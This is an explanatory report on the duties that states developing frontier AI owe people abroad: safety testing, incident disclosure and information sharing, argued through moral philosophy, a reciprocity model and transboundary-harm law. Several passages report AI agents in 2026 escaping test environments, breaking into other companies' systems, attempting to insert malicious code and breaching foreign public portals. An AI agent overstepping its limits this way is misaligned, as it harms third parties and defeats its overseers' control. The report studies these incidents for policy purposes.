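# What states developing frontier AI owe to people abroad: safety testing, incident disclosure and information sharing

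## The question and the concepts it depends on

Frontier AI systems are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, and the agents that developers build on them. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks by itself, for instance by writing and running code or filling in forms on websites. A few states host nearly all the development of these systems. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea. Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong had one each. "Notable" is a wider class than "frontier", and the computation used to train frontier models is more concentrated. Poleg charted a public database of models as it stood in August 2026 and found that the United States and China account for nearly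 all of the estimated total.

Frontier AI systems are used almost everywhere. Oweke, in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, calls AI a technology "developed by a few but deployed to many". People in Kenya or Iceland live with risks that companies in California or Hangzhou create, but they have no vote in either place and their governments have little power over the developers. In September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries, including Kenya and Iceland, and the president of the European Commission signed a joint statement demanding more testing and oversight, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Neither the United States nor China signed. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because the risks cross borders (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*).

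What, then, does the state where a company or an agency builds such a system owe to people elsewhere, or to their governments?

Some of the vocabulary comes from environmental law. The *state of origin* is the state in whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction or control, the risky activity takes place. An *affected state* is one whose territory or population the activity harms or is likely to harm, and *transboundary harm* is harm in one state caused by an activity in another. Applying these terms requires knowing where the activity takes place. Chesterman (2021) warned in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* that some AI systems may be impossible to link to any jurisdiction. This worry seems overdone for the training of frontier models, because training takes large data centres and the leading developers are well-known companies. It is more serious after release. Unrestricted "open weights",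 model files that anyone may download, alter and pass on, were the second most common form of release in Stanford HAI's data for 2025, and a modified copy may have no obvious link to any jurisdiction.

### What a state might owe, and to whom

A state of origin might owe three separate things:

- *Safety testing*: finding out, before a system goes into use, what damage it could do and whether its safeguards hold. If the state owes this to foreigners, the tests have to look for harm outside the country as well as inside it.
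- *Incident disclosure*: telling those concerned, promptly, that an accident or a loss of control has harmed them or may do so.
- *Information sharing*: passing on knowledge about risks when nothing has yet gone wrong, such as test results, newly found weaknesses and methods of evaluation.

Safety testing, incident disclosure and information sharing are separate practices, so an argument for one does not automatically support the others. A government could test every model thoroughly and keep the results secret, or report every accident without ever testing a model.

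All three appear in the September call, in which the leaders ask companies to accept mandatory testing and governments to share reports of serious incidents. When a state owes the duty, "testing" has to mean ensuring that someone competent runs the tests, whether its own institute or the developer under a legal requirement. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their September meeting on a channel for reporting AI incidents between their countries. The Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* ("How the two superpowers will tame artificial intelligence") points out that the leading companies in both countries do not supply the information the channel would carry. A state can report only the incidents it knows about, so a duty to warn other countries implies some duty to find out about incidents at home.

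Informing a foreign government is different from informing its people. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on AI security. Sensitive reporting under it goes through the channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026), so ordinary Canadians will learn nothing from that reporting. By contrast, signatories of the non-binding Paris call of 9 November 2026 promised to work on a public repository of non-sensitive information about AI risks, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. Governments can act on a warning in ways individuals cannot, such as by repairing public systems or alerting hospitals, but they can also withhold it. If the duty is owed only to the government, the government can presumably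 waive it, perhaps in return for access to the technology. It is harder for a government to bargain away a duty owed to its people.

### Developer, funder, regulator

Responsibility is legally simple when a state builds or operates an AI system through its own ministries, armed forces or laboratories. The 2001 Articles on State Responsibility are the standard statement of when a state answers for conduct, and Article 4 treats the acts of a state's organs as acts of the state. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) applies this rule even when an AI system carried out the individual action.

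It is hard to find a clear example of a state developing frontier AI itself. Industry produced 91.6% of the notable models of 2025, and none of the twenty organisations that Stanford HAI names for that year is a ministry or government agency. The closest is Tsinghua University, a public university in Beijing, with four models, but it is debatable whether a public university is an organ of the state. A list of published models also would not show a secret military programme.

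Canada is an example of a state that funds AI development. In the autumn of 2026 its government announced an investment of $1.6 billion in the Canadian AI company Cohere, Global News reported. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that the government is also putting $150 million into the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI. Cohere is not among Stanford HAI's twenty organisations, so Canada is a better example of a state funder than of a state backing frontier development. A government that buys shares and stays out of decisions also has less control than one that orders a model to its own specification. In either case, whether the company's conduct counts as the state's own depends on the legal test of *attribution*. State funding is likely to become more common, since Stanford HAI finds more governments pursuing "sovereign AI" strategies.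 The term *national AI programme* covers frontier development that a state runs, funds or directs.

Most frontier development happens outside such programmes, in private companies that the state hosts and regulates. In 2026 a United States government directive forced the developer Anthropic to take two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline, as SecurityWeek reported. Anthropic thought the security concern did not warrant the measure, and the dispute fed European distrust of American dominance in AI. Whether or not the directive was justified, it showed that the US government can stop a frontier model, so the government would struggle to argue that private development is beyond its control. Chinese regulators have also sent officials into laboratories to discuss limits on the release of the most advanced models, according to Delo. A regulating state is responsible for how well it supervises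 a company, not for the company's act as such. The law measures that supervision by *due diligence*, or reasonable effort in proportion to the risk.

### Moral obligation, legal obligation and promises

A moral obligation rests on reasons that hold whether or not anyone has made them law, for example that one should not endanger people who never agreed to the danger. A legal obligation needs a source, meaning an act or practice that the law recognises as making rules. If a government's testers found a dangerous fault in a model that foreign hospitals use, most people would say that the government ought to warn the hospitals, but the law might not require it to.

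Official language blurs the difference between a legal duty and voluntary reporting. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, a White House working group called the Super Intelligence Force declared in October 2026 that reporting security incidents was a national security duty for AI companies, not a voluntary step. The article relays a report by the American outlet Axios and mentions neither a way to check compliance nor a penalty. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report cases of agents breaking out of their test environments.

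International law comes mainly from treaties and custom. A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that consent to it. Customary international law is unwritten and binds all states. A customary rule exists where states generally behave in a certain way and accept that the law requires them to. The most important rule here is the *duty of prevention*, which requires a state to take care that activities under its control do not cause significant harm in other states. International courts also draw on general principles of law, such as good faith.

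These rules can apply to AI even if no treaty mentions it. Just Security's *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty* argues that international law is neutral between technologies. It cites the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, which held that the rules on the use of force apply to all weapons, whatever technology they use. The essay also warns against rushing into a new treaty, because negotiators seeking consensus may weaken standards that already bind states. This seems right, but a general duty of care doesn't specify which tests a state must require or how many hours it has to send a warning, and the essay concedes that there are more questions than answers.

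The third kind of commitment is a promise that creates no legal obligation, and most of what governments have said about frontier AI is of this kind. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) explains that the September call is not a binding regulation and sets no thresholds for intervention. The French presidency announced the Paris call without a timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that such a text will never work without regulators to follow it up.

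He may be too quick, because non-binding texts can grow into custom if states act on them and come to treat them as law. But custom depends heavily on the states most involved in an activity, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists neither the United States nor China among the Paris signatories either. Karadeglija reported that in the week of the September call, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejects any global scheme to control AI. Rejecting new rules does not release the United States from whatever the existing duty of prevention requires.

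A state *breaches* a duty when it fails to do what the duty requires. *Liability without breach* means having to pay for harm even after doing everything right. Suppose a state tests an AI agent carefully and warns its neighbours, but the agent still disables a port abroad. If the law requires only reasonable care, the state has committed no breach and owes no compensation. Under strict liability, someone must pay regardless of fault, but that may be the system's operator or a common fund rather than the state. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, includes strict liability and pooled compensation among the devices that AI law might borrow from nuclear, environmental and vaccine-injury schemes, and sees rivalry between states as the main obstacle.

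### Two meanings of "extraterritorial"

Lawyers use "extraterritorial" both for a duty that a state has towards people outside its territory and for a law that it applies to conduct outside its territory. As an example of the second, Britain has extended corporate criminal liability to conduct abroad in fields such as bribery, fraud and money laundering, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that the same approach will reach offences that AI agents commit or assist. A related example is the European Union's AI Act, under which the EU's AI Office is investigating OpenAI, an American company, over an incident in which the company's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face.

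This report is about the duty that states developing frontier AI have towards people abroad. Other countries' ability to apply their own laws to foreign developers matters here mostly as a substitute for that duty. The EU can make demands on OpenAI because OpenAI wants to sell in Europe. A small, poor country has no such leverage, so its people depend much more on what the developer's home state owes them.

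### How the harm travels

When someone misuses a model, the attacker, the developer and the victims can be in three different countries. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, one of the two initiators of the September call, named biological weapons made with AI's help, cyberattacks by agents and lethal autonomous systems among his worries, according to a Greek report, InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). In cases of misuse, the state of origin will say that the human wrongdoer is to blame for the damage. The strength of that defence depends on whether testing would have revealed the danger and safeguards would have blocked it.

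An agent may also do damage that nobody ordered. This was largely theoretical a few years ago, but a number of cases occurred in 2026. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* lists agents that broke out of testing environments into other companies' systems and tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. In a clear cross-border case, an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The damage has been modest so far. Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data. GovAI adds that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by companies and government evaluators, so the known cases are probably an undercount.

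AI can also fail inside a foreign country's own services. Oweke describes cancer-detection software, trained on data from rich countries, that misdiagnoses patients in the Global South, and AI tools in European asylum procedures that may send people back to persecution. These are not necessarily frontier systems, but hospitals and ministries that run on a frontier model also face faults that its makers never looked for. If a directive in Washington can take a model offline, it can presumably also interrupt a clinic abroad that relies on that model. Responsibility is more divided than with a runaway agent, because a foreign government or company chose to install the system.

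Loss of control with worldwide effects would be different in scale. A developer would no longer be able to stop its system, or many copies of it. No such event has happened, and the evidence consists of forecasts and of smaller failures that might or might not foreshadow it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills the human race by the end of the decade above 10 per cent, The Straits Times reported. Whether or not this estimate is right, notice after the event would be worth little and compensation perhaps nothing, so nearly all the value of the three duties would lie in testing and in warnings beforehand.

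This report starts with the moral case, because it bears on what states owe where the law doesn't address the question. It then covers the law of transboundary harm, human rights law, and the practical content of the duties: testing before release, the warnings that states learned to give each other about nuclear accidents, and the reporting of AI incidents. It ends with compensation, enforcement and the proposals for a treaty.

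## The moral arguments from harm, consent and reciprocity

A government can have moral reasons, independent of any treaty, to protect people abroad. It may be putting them in danger or making decisions for them without their consent. It may also need their governments to protect its own people in the same way. The arguments from these reasons have different weaknesses and do not all support the same duties.

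### Imposing a risk on people abroad

The argument from harm has five premises:

1. Anyone who imposes a serious risk on other people needs a justification.
2. A state that develops frontier AI imposes such a risk on people abroad, and a state that hosts private developers allows them to impose it.
3. A border between the people who create a risk and the people who bear it does not remove the need for a justification.
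4. A justification fails if the state could have reduced the danger substantially at a modest cost and chose not to.
5. Testing and warnings are the least costly ways to reduce the danger. Giving up development would reduce it more, at a far higher price.

It follows that the state owes people abroad testing and warnings. It is easy to accept that borders make no difference here. Someone who fires a rifle across a border cannot defend himself by saying that the person he might have hit was a foreigner. Philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to say what is wrong with imposing a risk when nobody gets hurt, even though it seems just as obvious that doing so needs a justification.

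In *The Realm of Rights*, the philosopher Thomson (1990) accepts that people have claims against others not to be harmed by them, but she thinks someone can infringe such a claim without being at fault. In one of her examples, a man comes home and flips his light switch, as he does every evening, and a series of unpredictable coincidences causes a flash of electricity that burns his neighbour. He is not to blame, but Thomson thinks he has infringed the neighbour's claim.

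Thomson doubts that there is a similar claim against risk. In one example, a man clearing his land throws a log onto the highway, and nobody trips over it. He put a neighbour who walks there every morning at some risk and, to a tiny degree, also somebody in Hong Kong who might have flown in and stumbled. Thomson would rather not have a theory in which he has infringed the rights of everyone who could have reached that road. A claim against *high* risks is no easier to define, because the same log might cause a bruise, a broken arm or a death. Yet she thinks it plainly wrong to play Russian roulette on someone, even if the gun doesn't go off and the victim never finds out, because the act imposes a high risk without justification. So imposing a risk can require justification even if nobody has a right against risk as such.

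Thomson's explanation works best when one person runs a high risk. The risk from a frontier model is usually small for any one person abroad and adds up only over whole populations. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, discusses a case from the philosopher David McCarthy in which someone has a toxic chemical to dump. He can dump it in a pond he shares with one neighbour, who then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. Or he can dump it in a river with a million people downstream, each with a one-in-a-million chance, which is much closer to releasing a model worldwide. If only risks above a threshold between those two figures count, the river is the better choice, even though the chance that somebody downstream comes to harm is nearly two in three.

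McCarthy's solution is to treat every risk, however small, as an infringement of rights, but to allow risks imposed for good enough reasons. Making toast would then infringe the neighbours' rights, since toasters sometimes start fires, and a right that can be overridden by a wish for toast seems to offer little protection. Smith instead distinguishes the probability of a harm from its normalcy, which is roughly whether the harm would call for a special explanation. If a toaster burns down the house next door, something has gone wrong that needs explaining. But suppose someone picks one of a hundred thousand revolvers, only one of them loaded, and fires it at a sleeper. No special explanation is needed if it turns out to be the loaded one. A few years ago, an AI agent's escape from its test environment would have needed a lot of explaining. After the incidents of 2026 it needs less, so releasing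 an untested agent is harder to compare with making toast.

Thomson explains the log case differently: the man acted wrongly because the law forbids throwing logs into the highway. If the town had set aside a stretch of road for dumping logs, he would have done nothing wrong by dumping his there. This explanation doesn't carry over to AI, because the state of origin writes the rules for its own developers. That state cannot make a risk acceptable in Kenya by permitting it in California, just as a town cannot license its residents to dump logs on the next town's road.

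On a more demanding view, everyone has a provisional right not to be exposed to risk, which gives way only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that also benefits them. Driving more or less passes this test, since most of the people whom cars endanger also travel in them. Applying the test requires knowing each person's role. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, proposes sorting people into the risk-exposed, the beneficiaries and the decision-makers, then looking for ethically problematic combinations of these roles, since one person can have several. American officials have all three roles when they approve a model. A farmer in Malawi who has never used one is exposed to the risk but neither benefits nor decides, which seems about the worst combination possible.

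A government that only regulates private developers may reply that it imposes nothing. Thomson's account of causation weakens this reply, because two people can each cause the same harm, and a causal chain can run through somebody else's free choice. It's still debatable whether a government that permits a release has caused what follows. But one can have a duty to deal with a danger one didn't create. Thomson thinks that someone with an abandoned baby on his doorstep ought to do something for it, if only take it in and call the police, while a man in the city across the river has no such duty. The state of origin is in the householder's position because it can inspect a developer or order a model offline, as the United States did with Anthropic in 2026, while Malawi's government can do neither.

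The claim that testing and warnings impose little burden needs some qualification. A private warning to a foreign government takes little effort, but publishing a newly found weakness may help attackers before anyone has repaired it. Tests of frontier models can be expensive, and a test that finds nothing may make people careless. Still, one argument for testing doesn't depend on how often tests find problems. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek, whose work on risk is discussed in a review on the site Jotwell, holds that morality requires reasonable care in investigating the relevant facts before one acts. If he is right, a government that lets a developer release a model without looking into its dangers has done wrong, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

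How far a state can rely on paying for damage afterwards depends on the damage. Endörfer observes that banning highly beneficial activities because they are risky would mean giving up a great deal, and expects compensation to play a large part in any compromise. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes that it is wrong to impose a risk of reparable harm if the harm would be greater than anyone could realistically repair. A state could answer for a broken payment system abroad partly by promising to pay for the damage, but it could make no credible promise to pay for a worldwide loss of control over AI.

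### A test that is worth it for the world but not for the state

Suppose, using invented figures, that testing a new model costs $500 million and that acting on the results cuts the chance of a $1 trillion worldwide loss by 0.1 percentage points. The expected gain is 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion, so the test is worth twice its cost to the world as a whole. Suppose also that the state where the model is developed has 4.1 per cent of the world's population, about the share of the United States, and counts only its own people's losses. If the loss would fall equally on everyone, the state's expected gain is $41 million, which is less than the $500 million cost, so it skips the test.

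A rich country would probably lose more per head, but even a state whose citizens would bear a quarter of the loss would gain only $250 million from the test, half of what it costs.

A state could treat foreigners' losses as half as important as its citizens' and still reach the better decision, which is to run the test. Let *w* be the weight it gives to a dollar lost abroad compared with a dollar lost at home. In millions of dollars, the test is worth paying for if 41 + 959*w* ≥ 500, which is true when *w* is at least about 0.48. Other countries could also pay the missing $459 million and still be better off. But they would then be paying a foreign state to stop endangering them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that whoever creates a risk has to justify it.

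The calculation uses expected value, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) says this is the standard meaning of "risk" in professional risk analysis and argues that it leaves out too much. Hardly anyone knows the exact probabilities outside textbook cases with dice and coins. Nobody can say whether a particular test of an AI model cuts the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, by 1 point or not at all, and a government that would rather not pay for the test can always choose a lower number. Hansson thinks it would be irrational and morally indefensible to ignore every early sign of danger that falls short of full scientific proof. The break-ins by AI agents into other companies' systems in 2026 did modest damage, but they were surely such early signs.

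Hansson also notes that societies spend far more to save people they can identify, such as trapped miners, than to save "statistical victims", whom nobody can identify. He finds this difference hard to defend, since the suffering seems the same. A test before release protects only statistical victims, most of them foreigners, whereas a warning about an agent that has already entered a hospital's network protects particular patients. Governments may therefore find it easier to agree on warnings than on tests, even where the tests would prevent more harm.

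### States as trustees

Some lawyers think states owe foreigners more than taking care not to harm them. In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti (2013) says sovereignty used to be like owning a large estate and is now like owning a small apartment in a crowded high-rise that nobody can leave. He concludes that governments are trustees of humanity as well as of their own people. In *AJIL Symposium*, an online debate about the article, Benvenisti (2013) gives several grounds for this. He argues that people cannot govern their own lives if decisions made abroad shape them. He also argues that all individuals have equal moral worth, so a government has to justify treating foreigners differently, and that the earth belongs to everyone, so states owe others an explanation for keeping parts of it to themselves.

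Benvenisti deliberately keeps these duties minimal. A state should take foreigners' interests into account, give a voice to those it affects, and accommodate foreign interests where it loses nothing by doing so. In catastrophes it may have to accept some loss. It may still put its citizens first, and it has these duties whether or not other states reciprocate. A prompt warning to another government nearly always meets this standard, because the state gives up so little by sending it. The $500 million test is not free, so on Benvenisti's terms whether it is required depends on whether the danger counts as a catastrophe.

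Christopher McCrudden (2013), a human rights lawyer, sympathises with Benvenisti's conclusion but objects in *AJIL Symposium* that Benvenisti never explains why people have equal moral worth or how such a broad duty follows from it, and that there is no evidence that humanity ever entrusted territory to states. He also worries about the duty's scope, because it would cover any decision that may harm anyone abroad, and Haiti would owe it to the United States just as the United States owes it to Haiti. He is also wary of the word "trusteeship" because colonial powers favoured it.

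Benvenisti (2015), in *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, concedes that ideas of trusteeship have been used to defend European colonies, by the eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel among others. But he answers that the concept assumes people have no reason to trust their trustees, so the trustees have to prove that they serve the people's interests. This seems to be the most useful part of the theory for AI. If a government says that its companies' models are safe for the world, it's up to that government to produce the evidence. More recently, Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, found support in the International Court of Justice's 2025 climate opinion, which uses the phrase "trustees of humanity" when it discusses fairness between generations. The court's use of the phrase doesn't answer McCrudden's objections, though. The argument from harm avoids most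 of them, because it concerns serious danger and doesn't depend on an account of who gave states their land.

### Consent and the all-affected principle

People who agree to a risk have much less to complain about if it harms them. Nobody asked most of the world whether they accept the risks of frontier AI, and many people would say this is unjust even if no one is harmed.

The all-affected principle holds that people should be able to influence collective decisions that affect them (Fung and Gray 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, explains that the principle is appealing because having a say lets people shape their lives together with others and limit the risks they face, rather than being at the mercy of forces they barely control.

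Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, starts from the problem that a democracy needs an electorate before it can vote on anything, including who belongs to the electorate. He proposes including everyone whom a decision might *possibly* affect, and he reads "affected" as covering anything that might happen as a result. An electorate limited to the people whom a decision actually affects would be unworkable, because who they are depends on what the voters decide, so nobody could list the voters until after the vote. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, hold that any complete version of the principle has to specify whether actual, probable or possible effects count.

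Goodin's version of the all-affected principle would include nearly everyone alive in a decision to release a frontier model. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that his reading is the only coherent one, but objects that it can no longer show where a democracy's boundaries should run, which was the principle's purpose. If people have a say because of their interests, it also isn't obvious that everyone's say should be equal. A hospital patient in Reykjavik whose treatment depends on a model has more at stake than someone whose country hardly uses it. A narrower rule, under which only people subject to a law may vote on it, would leave out almost everyone abroad. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that even the best version of this rule needs the all-affected principle as a supplement.

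A world vote on each model is not feasible, but people abroad could have influence in other ways, such as a right to submit objections before a release. Fung and Gray point out that states organised by territory give outsiders no democratic way to influence decisions. So it makes sense to ask whether people abroad have consented in some other way.

*Actual consent* is rare. A user in Brazil who accepts a chatbot's terms of service may have agreed to some of the risks of using it, but her neighbour has not, and an AI-assisted cyberattack could shut down the hospital they both use. Their government would need to understand the danger before it could consent for them, and Oweke notes that most governments have limited insight into how developers build these systems. Some governments also represent their people badly. And the leaders who signed the September call were objecting to present arrangements.

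*Tacit consent* is consent that someone gives by staying silent or carrying on as usual. It counts only if the person had a reasonable way to refuse. David Hume made the classic objection, comparing tacit consent to saying that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep accepts the captain's authority because he doesn't jump into the sea. A country can ban a foreign chatbot, but it can't opt out of a world that contains the model, just as the tenants in Benvenisti's analogy can't leave their high-rise.

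*Hypothetical consent* is what people would agree to if asked under fair conditions. Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, but imagining one may still help to work out fair terms. Many people would probably accept some risk from AI in exchange for better medicine, but it is hard to imagine them doing so without asking for tests and warnings. A government that relies on hypothetical consent must therefore also accept the conditions people would attach. People with little to gain from AI and no savings to fall back on might refuse altogether, and it isn't clear whose imagined answer should count.

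Disclosure can partly substitute for consent, but only if it reaches people in time and in a form they can use. A surgeon who explains the risks of an operation and then operates without asking has informed the patient but has no consent. Likewise, a state that publishes its test results hasn't asked anyone for permission. But the patient can leave the hospital, while most people can't avoid the effects of AI, so information may be the best they can get. It allows them to protect themselves, by repairing a system or keeping a model out of an emergency ward, and to object before it's too late.

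### What compatriots and benefits change

Thomas Nagel's 2005 article *The Problem of Global Justice* suggests a reply to the consent argument. Nagel holds that the full demands of justice apply between people who live under one sovereign, because the state coerces them and claims to act in their name. The United States doesn't claim to act in Kenyans' name, so on this view it doesn't owe them the same justification for its decisions that it owes Americans, and their lack of a vote isn't an injustice. But even if Nagel is right about consent, the argument from harm holds, because he also accepts a minimal morality that covers everybody. It protects basic rights against violence and requires relief from extreme danger when people can provide it without serious sacrifice.

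David Miller, in *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), defends special duties between members of the same nation. He thinks a state may put compatriots first when deciding whom to help, but has little or no room to favour them when its own acts would violate people's basic rights. A state that runs a national AI programme creates the danger itself, so it can hardly appeal to partiality. A state that fails to restrain a private company falls somewhere between violating rights and failing to help, and may perhaps give its own people's safety more weight. In the example above, it could give foreigners' safety a weight as low as about 0.48 before the test stopped being worthwhile. Miller doesn't give a number, but a weight of zero would mean ignoring foreigners altogether, which is not partiality in his sense.

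The benefits of frontier AI to people abroad may justify developing it, but not developing it carelessly. Frontier models help scientists and doctors everywhere, including in countries that have no AI industry and didn't pay for the research. The lives this saves should count alongside the risks, and some will say that foreigners therefore have no complaint. But the benefits often go to different people from those who bear the risks, and customers usually pay for what they get. A vaccine maker can't skip safety trials just because its vaccine will save lives. The benefit would be an argument against testing only if testing delayed a great benefit for a long time.

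### When it pays to warn another state

Reciprocity can mean fairness or self-interest. If a state has relied on other countries' warnings, it seems unfair for it to stay silent when its own systems go wrong. This moral reason to disclose holds even if silence would be more convenient and nobody would find out. A state also has a self-interested reason to send warnings, which is to keep receiving them. McCrudden lists enlightened self-interest and promises among the grounds for duties abroad that Benvenisti passes over.

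A simple model shows when self-interest is enough to keep two states warning each other of AI incidents, as they have agreed to do. Each warning places a burden *c* on the sender, in staff time, embarrassment and secrets revealed, and gives the recipient a benefit *b*. Each year the first state has an incident with probability *r*₁ and the second with probability *r*₂. The discount factor *d* is the value today of one unit of benefit next year, so if *d* = 0.9, ten units next year are worth nine now. If either state withholds a warning, the agreement ends permanently.

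Suppose the first state has just had an incident. Sending a notice costs *c*. Staying silent saves that cost but forfeits the value of the arrangement in every later year, which is the benefit it expects from its partner's notices, *r*₂*b*, minus the expected cost of its own, *r*₁*c*. Adding up all later years gives *d* + *d*² + *d*³ and so on, which comes to *d*/(1 − *d*). So sending pays if

*c* ≤ (*d*/(1 − *d*)) × (*r*₂*b* − *r*₁*c*)

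With *c* = 2, *b* = 10, *d* = 0.9 and both rates at 0.1, the right-hand side is 9 × (1 − 0.2) = 7.2, well above the cost of 2. The states warn each other. If the partner's rate is only 0.02, the right-hand side is 9 × (0.2 − 0.2) = 0, and the first state stays silent. Small changes to the other assumptions can have the same effect:

| Situation | Cost of sending | Expected loss from silence | Does sending pay? |
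|---|---|---|---|
| Both rates 0.1 | 2 | 7.2 | Yes |
| Partner's rate 0.02 | 2 | 0 | No |
| Partner has nothing to report | 2 | −1.8 | No |
| Both rates 0.1, but a notice costs 5 | 5 | 4.5 | No |
| Both rates 0.1, but the partner discovers only one silence in four | 2 | 1.8 | No |

A state that expects its silence to go unnoticed has little self-interested reason to report an incident, and the known incidents of 2026 are probably an undercount. The threat to end the arrangement permanently is also rather implausible, because both sides may do better by starting again after one fails to warn the other. A state that expects to be forgiven quickly has less to lose by staying silent.

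Reciprocity has the best prospects between two states with similar AI industries, and the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September fits this pattern. Between unequal states, only the one with fewer incidents has a selfish reason to send notices. With incident rates of 0.1 and 0.02, keeping the arrangement is worth 8.64 to that state, which has few notices to send, while the state with the frontier companies has many.

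### What states without frontier programmes can offer

On the narrow version of the model, most countries can't expect others to warn them out of self-interest, because without frontier laboratories they have no laboratory accidents to report in return. But *r*₂ is better understood as the chance that a partner has useful information to share. If doctors at a hospital in Nairobi see a model fail on their patients, they have information that the developer probably lacks, and the same fault may affect American patients too. Countries that collect such reports can become more valuable partners without building models themselves.

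They can also offer things other than warnings, such as access to their markets, sites and electricity for data centres, a specialised testing institute or chipmaking equipment. In the model, warning a partner with nothing to report is worthwhile only if the partner provides other benefits worth about 0.42 a year, roughly a fifth of what a state loses by giving a single notice. The partner must also be able to withhold these benefits if the warnings stop. Iceland might manage this with electricity, but Malawi would find it harder.

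States that rarely have anything useful to report would benefit from acting together. If ten states each have a 1 per cent chance of producing a useful report in a given year, none of them is worth warning on its own. As a group that shares its reports, they are worth as much as the equal partner in the first row of the table, provided that notifying all ten is no more burdensome than notifying one and that all ten stop reporting if any of them is left out. Holding such a group together isn't easy, because a powerful state can offer a few members better terms separately.

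An argument from fairness covers somewhat more people. Users and workers in poorer countries supply data, money and labour for frontier AI, and they have arguably done their share already. But the poorest people, who have contributed least and have the least to bargain with, would still get the least protection, so their claim has to rest on something other than exchange.

### Which duties follow, and to whom

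The argument from harm gives the best support for safety testing, because it requires a state to find out about a danger before exposing people to it. It also supports disclosing incidents when a warning could still limit the damage, and sharing other information that people need to protect themselves. The state owes these duties to the individuals at risk, whose lives human rights law also protects. A warning may have to go through their government, but that government should pass it on and has no right to trade it away.

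The argument from consent mainly supports information sharing and disclosure, which have to be public as far as security allows, since people can't object to a risk that only their ministers know about. It also supports testing, though less directly, because a state that has tested nothing has little to disclose. If Nagel is right that only citizens have a claim to a say, the argument does very little to support duties to people abroad.

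Reciprocity supports incident disclosure and information sharing between governments that have something to exchange. Governments can waive these duties or decide what to ask for in return, because the duties come from a bargain between them. Reciprocity gives a state a reason to test only as far as it needs to in order to find the incidents it must report. Duties to the farmer in Malawi, whose government has almost nothing to offer in return, must rest almost entirely on the argument from harm.

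## How the duty to prevent harm across borders works

The argument from harm has a legal counterpart, the duty of prevention, which also protects countries with nothing to offer in return. The duty is part of customary international law, so a state can't escape it by leaving a treaty. The United States has left the Paris Agreement, for example, but customary law on climate change still binds it, as Foster points out in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law*.

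A state that accuses another of breaching the duty has to show that:

1. the activity took place under the other state's jurisdiction or control;
2. it carried a risk of significant harm elsewhere;
3. the other state knew of the risk or should have known;
4. the law required a certain level of care in those circumstances;
5. the other state took less care than that.

The fullest written version of the rule is the articles on prevention by the International Law Commission (2001), a body of lawyers whom the UN General Assembly elects to write down and develop international law. Their former rapporteur, Pemmaraju (2023), recounts in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the General Assembly took note of the articles. States never turned them into a treaty, but they carry weight because courts rely on them to work out what customary international law requires,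 as the International Court of Justice did in its climate opinion of July 2025.

### An activity under the state's jurisdiction or control

The rule's founding case concerned a private company's metal smelter at Trail in British Columbia, a few miles north of the American border. Its sulphur dioxide drifted into the State of Washington and damaged crops, trees and soil, according to a summary by UNEP, the UN's environment programme. In 1935 Canada and the United States agreed to let three arbitrators settle the matter. The United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941) reproduces their two awards. In 1938 the arbitrators found that the fumes had done damage since 1932, ordered compensation and had emissions monitored for a trial period. In 1941 they ordered the smelter to cause no further damage in Washington and set up permanent controls on its emissions.

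In the 1941 award, the arbitrators held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. They limited this rule to cases "of serious consequence" with "clear and convincing" evidence. The company had produced the fumes, but Canada had a duty to ensure that the company's conduct met Canada's obligations under international law.

*Trail Smelter Arbitration (US v. Canada)* was a rather weak precedent for the rest of the world. Both governments had agreed to the arbitration, and their agreement required the arbitrators to apply American law and practice as well as international law. The arbitrators relied heavily on the US Supreme Court's decisions in disputes between American states. The principle has authority today because other courts and governments later adopted it.

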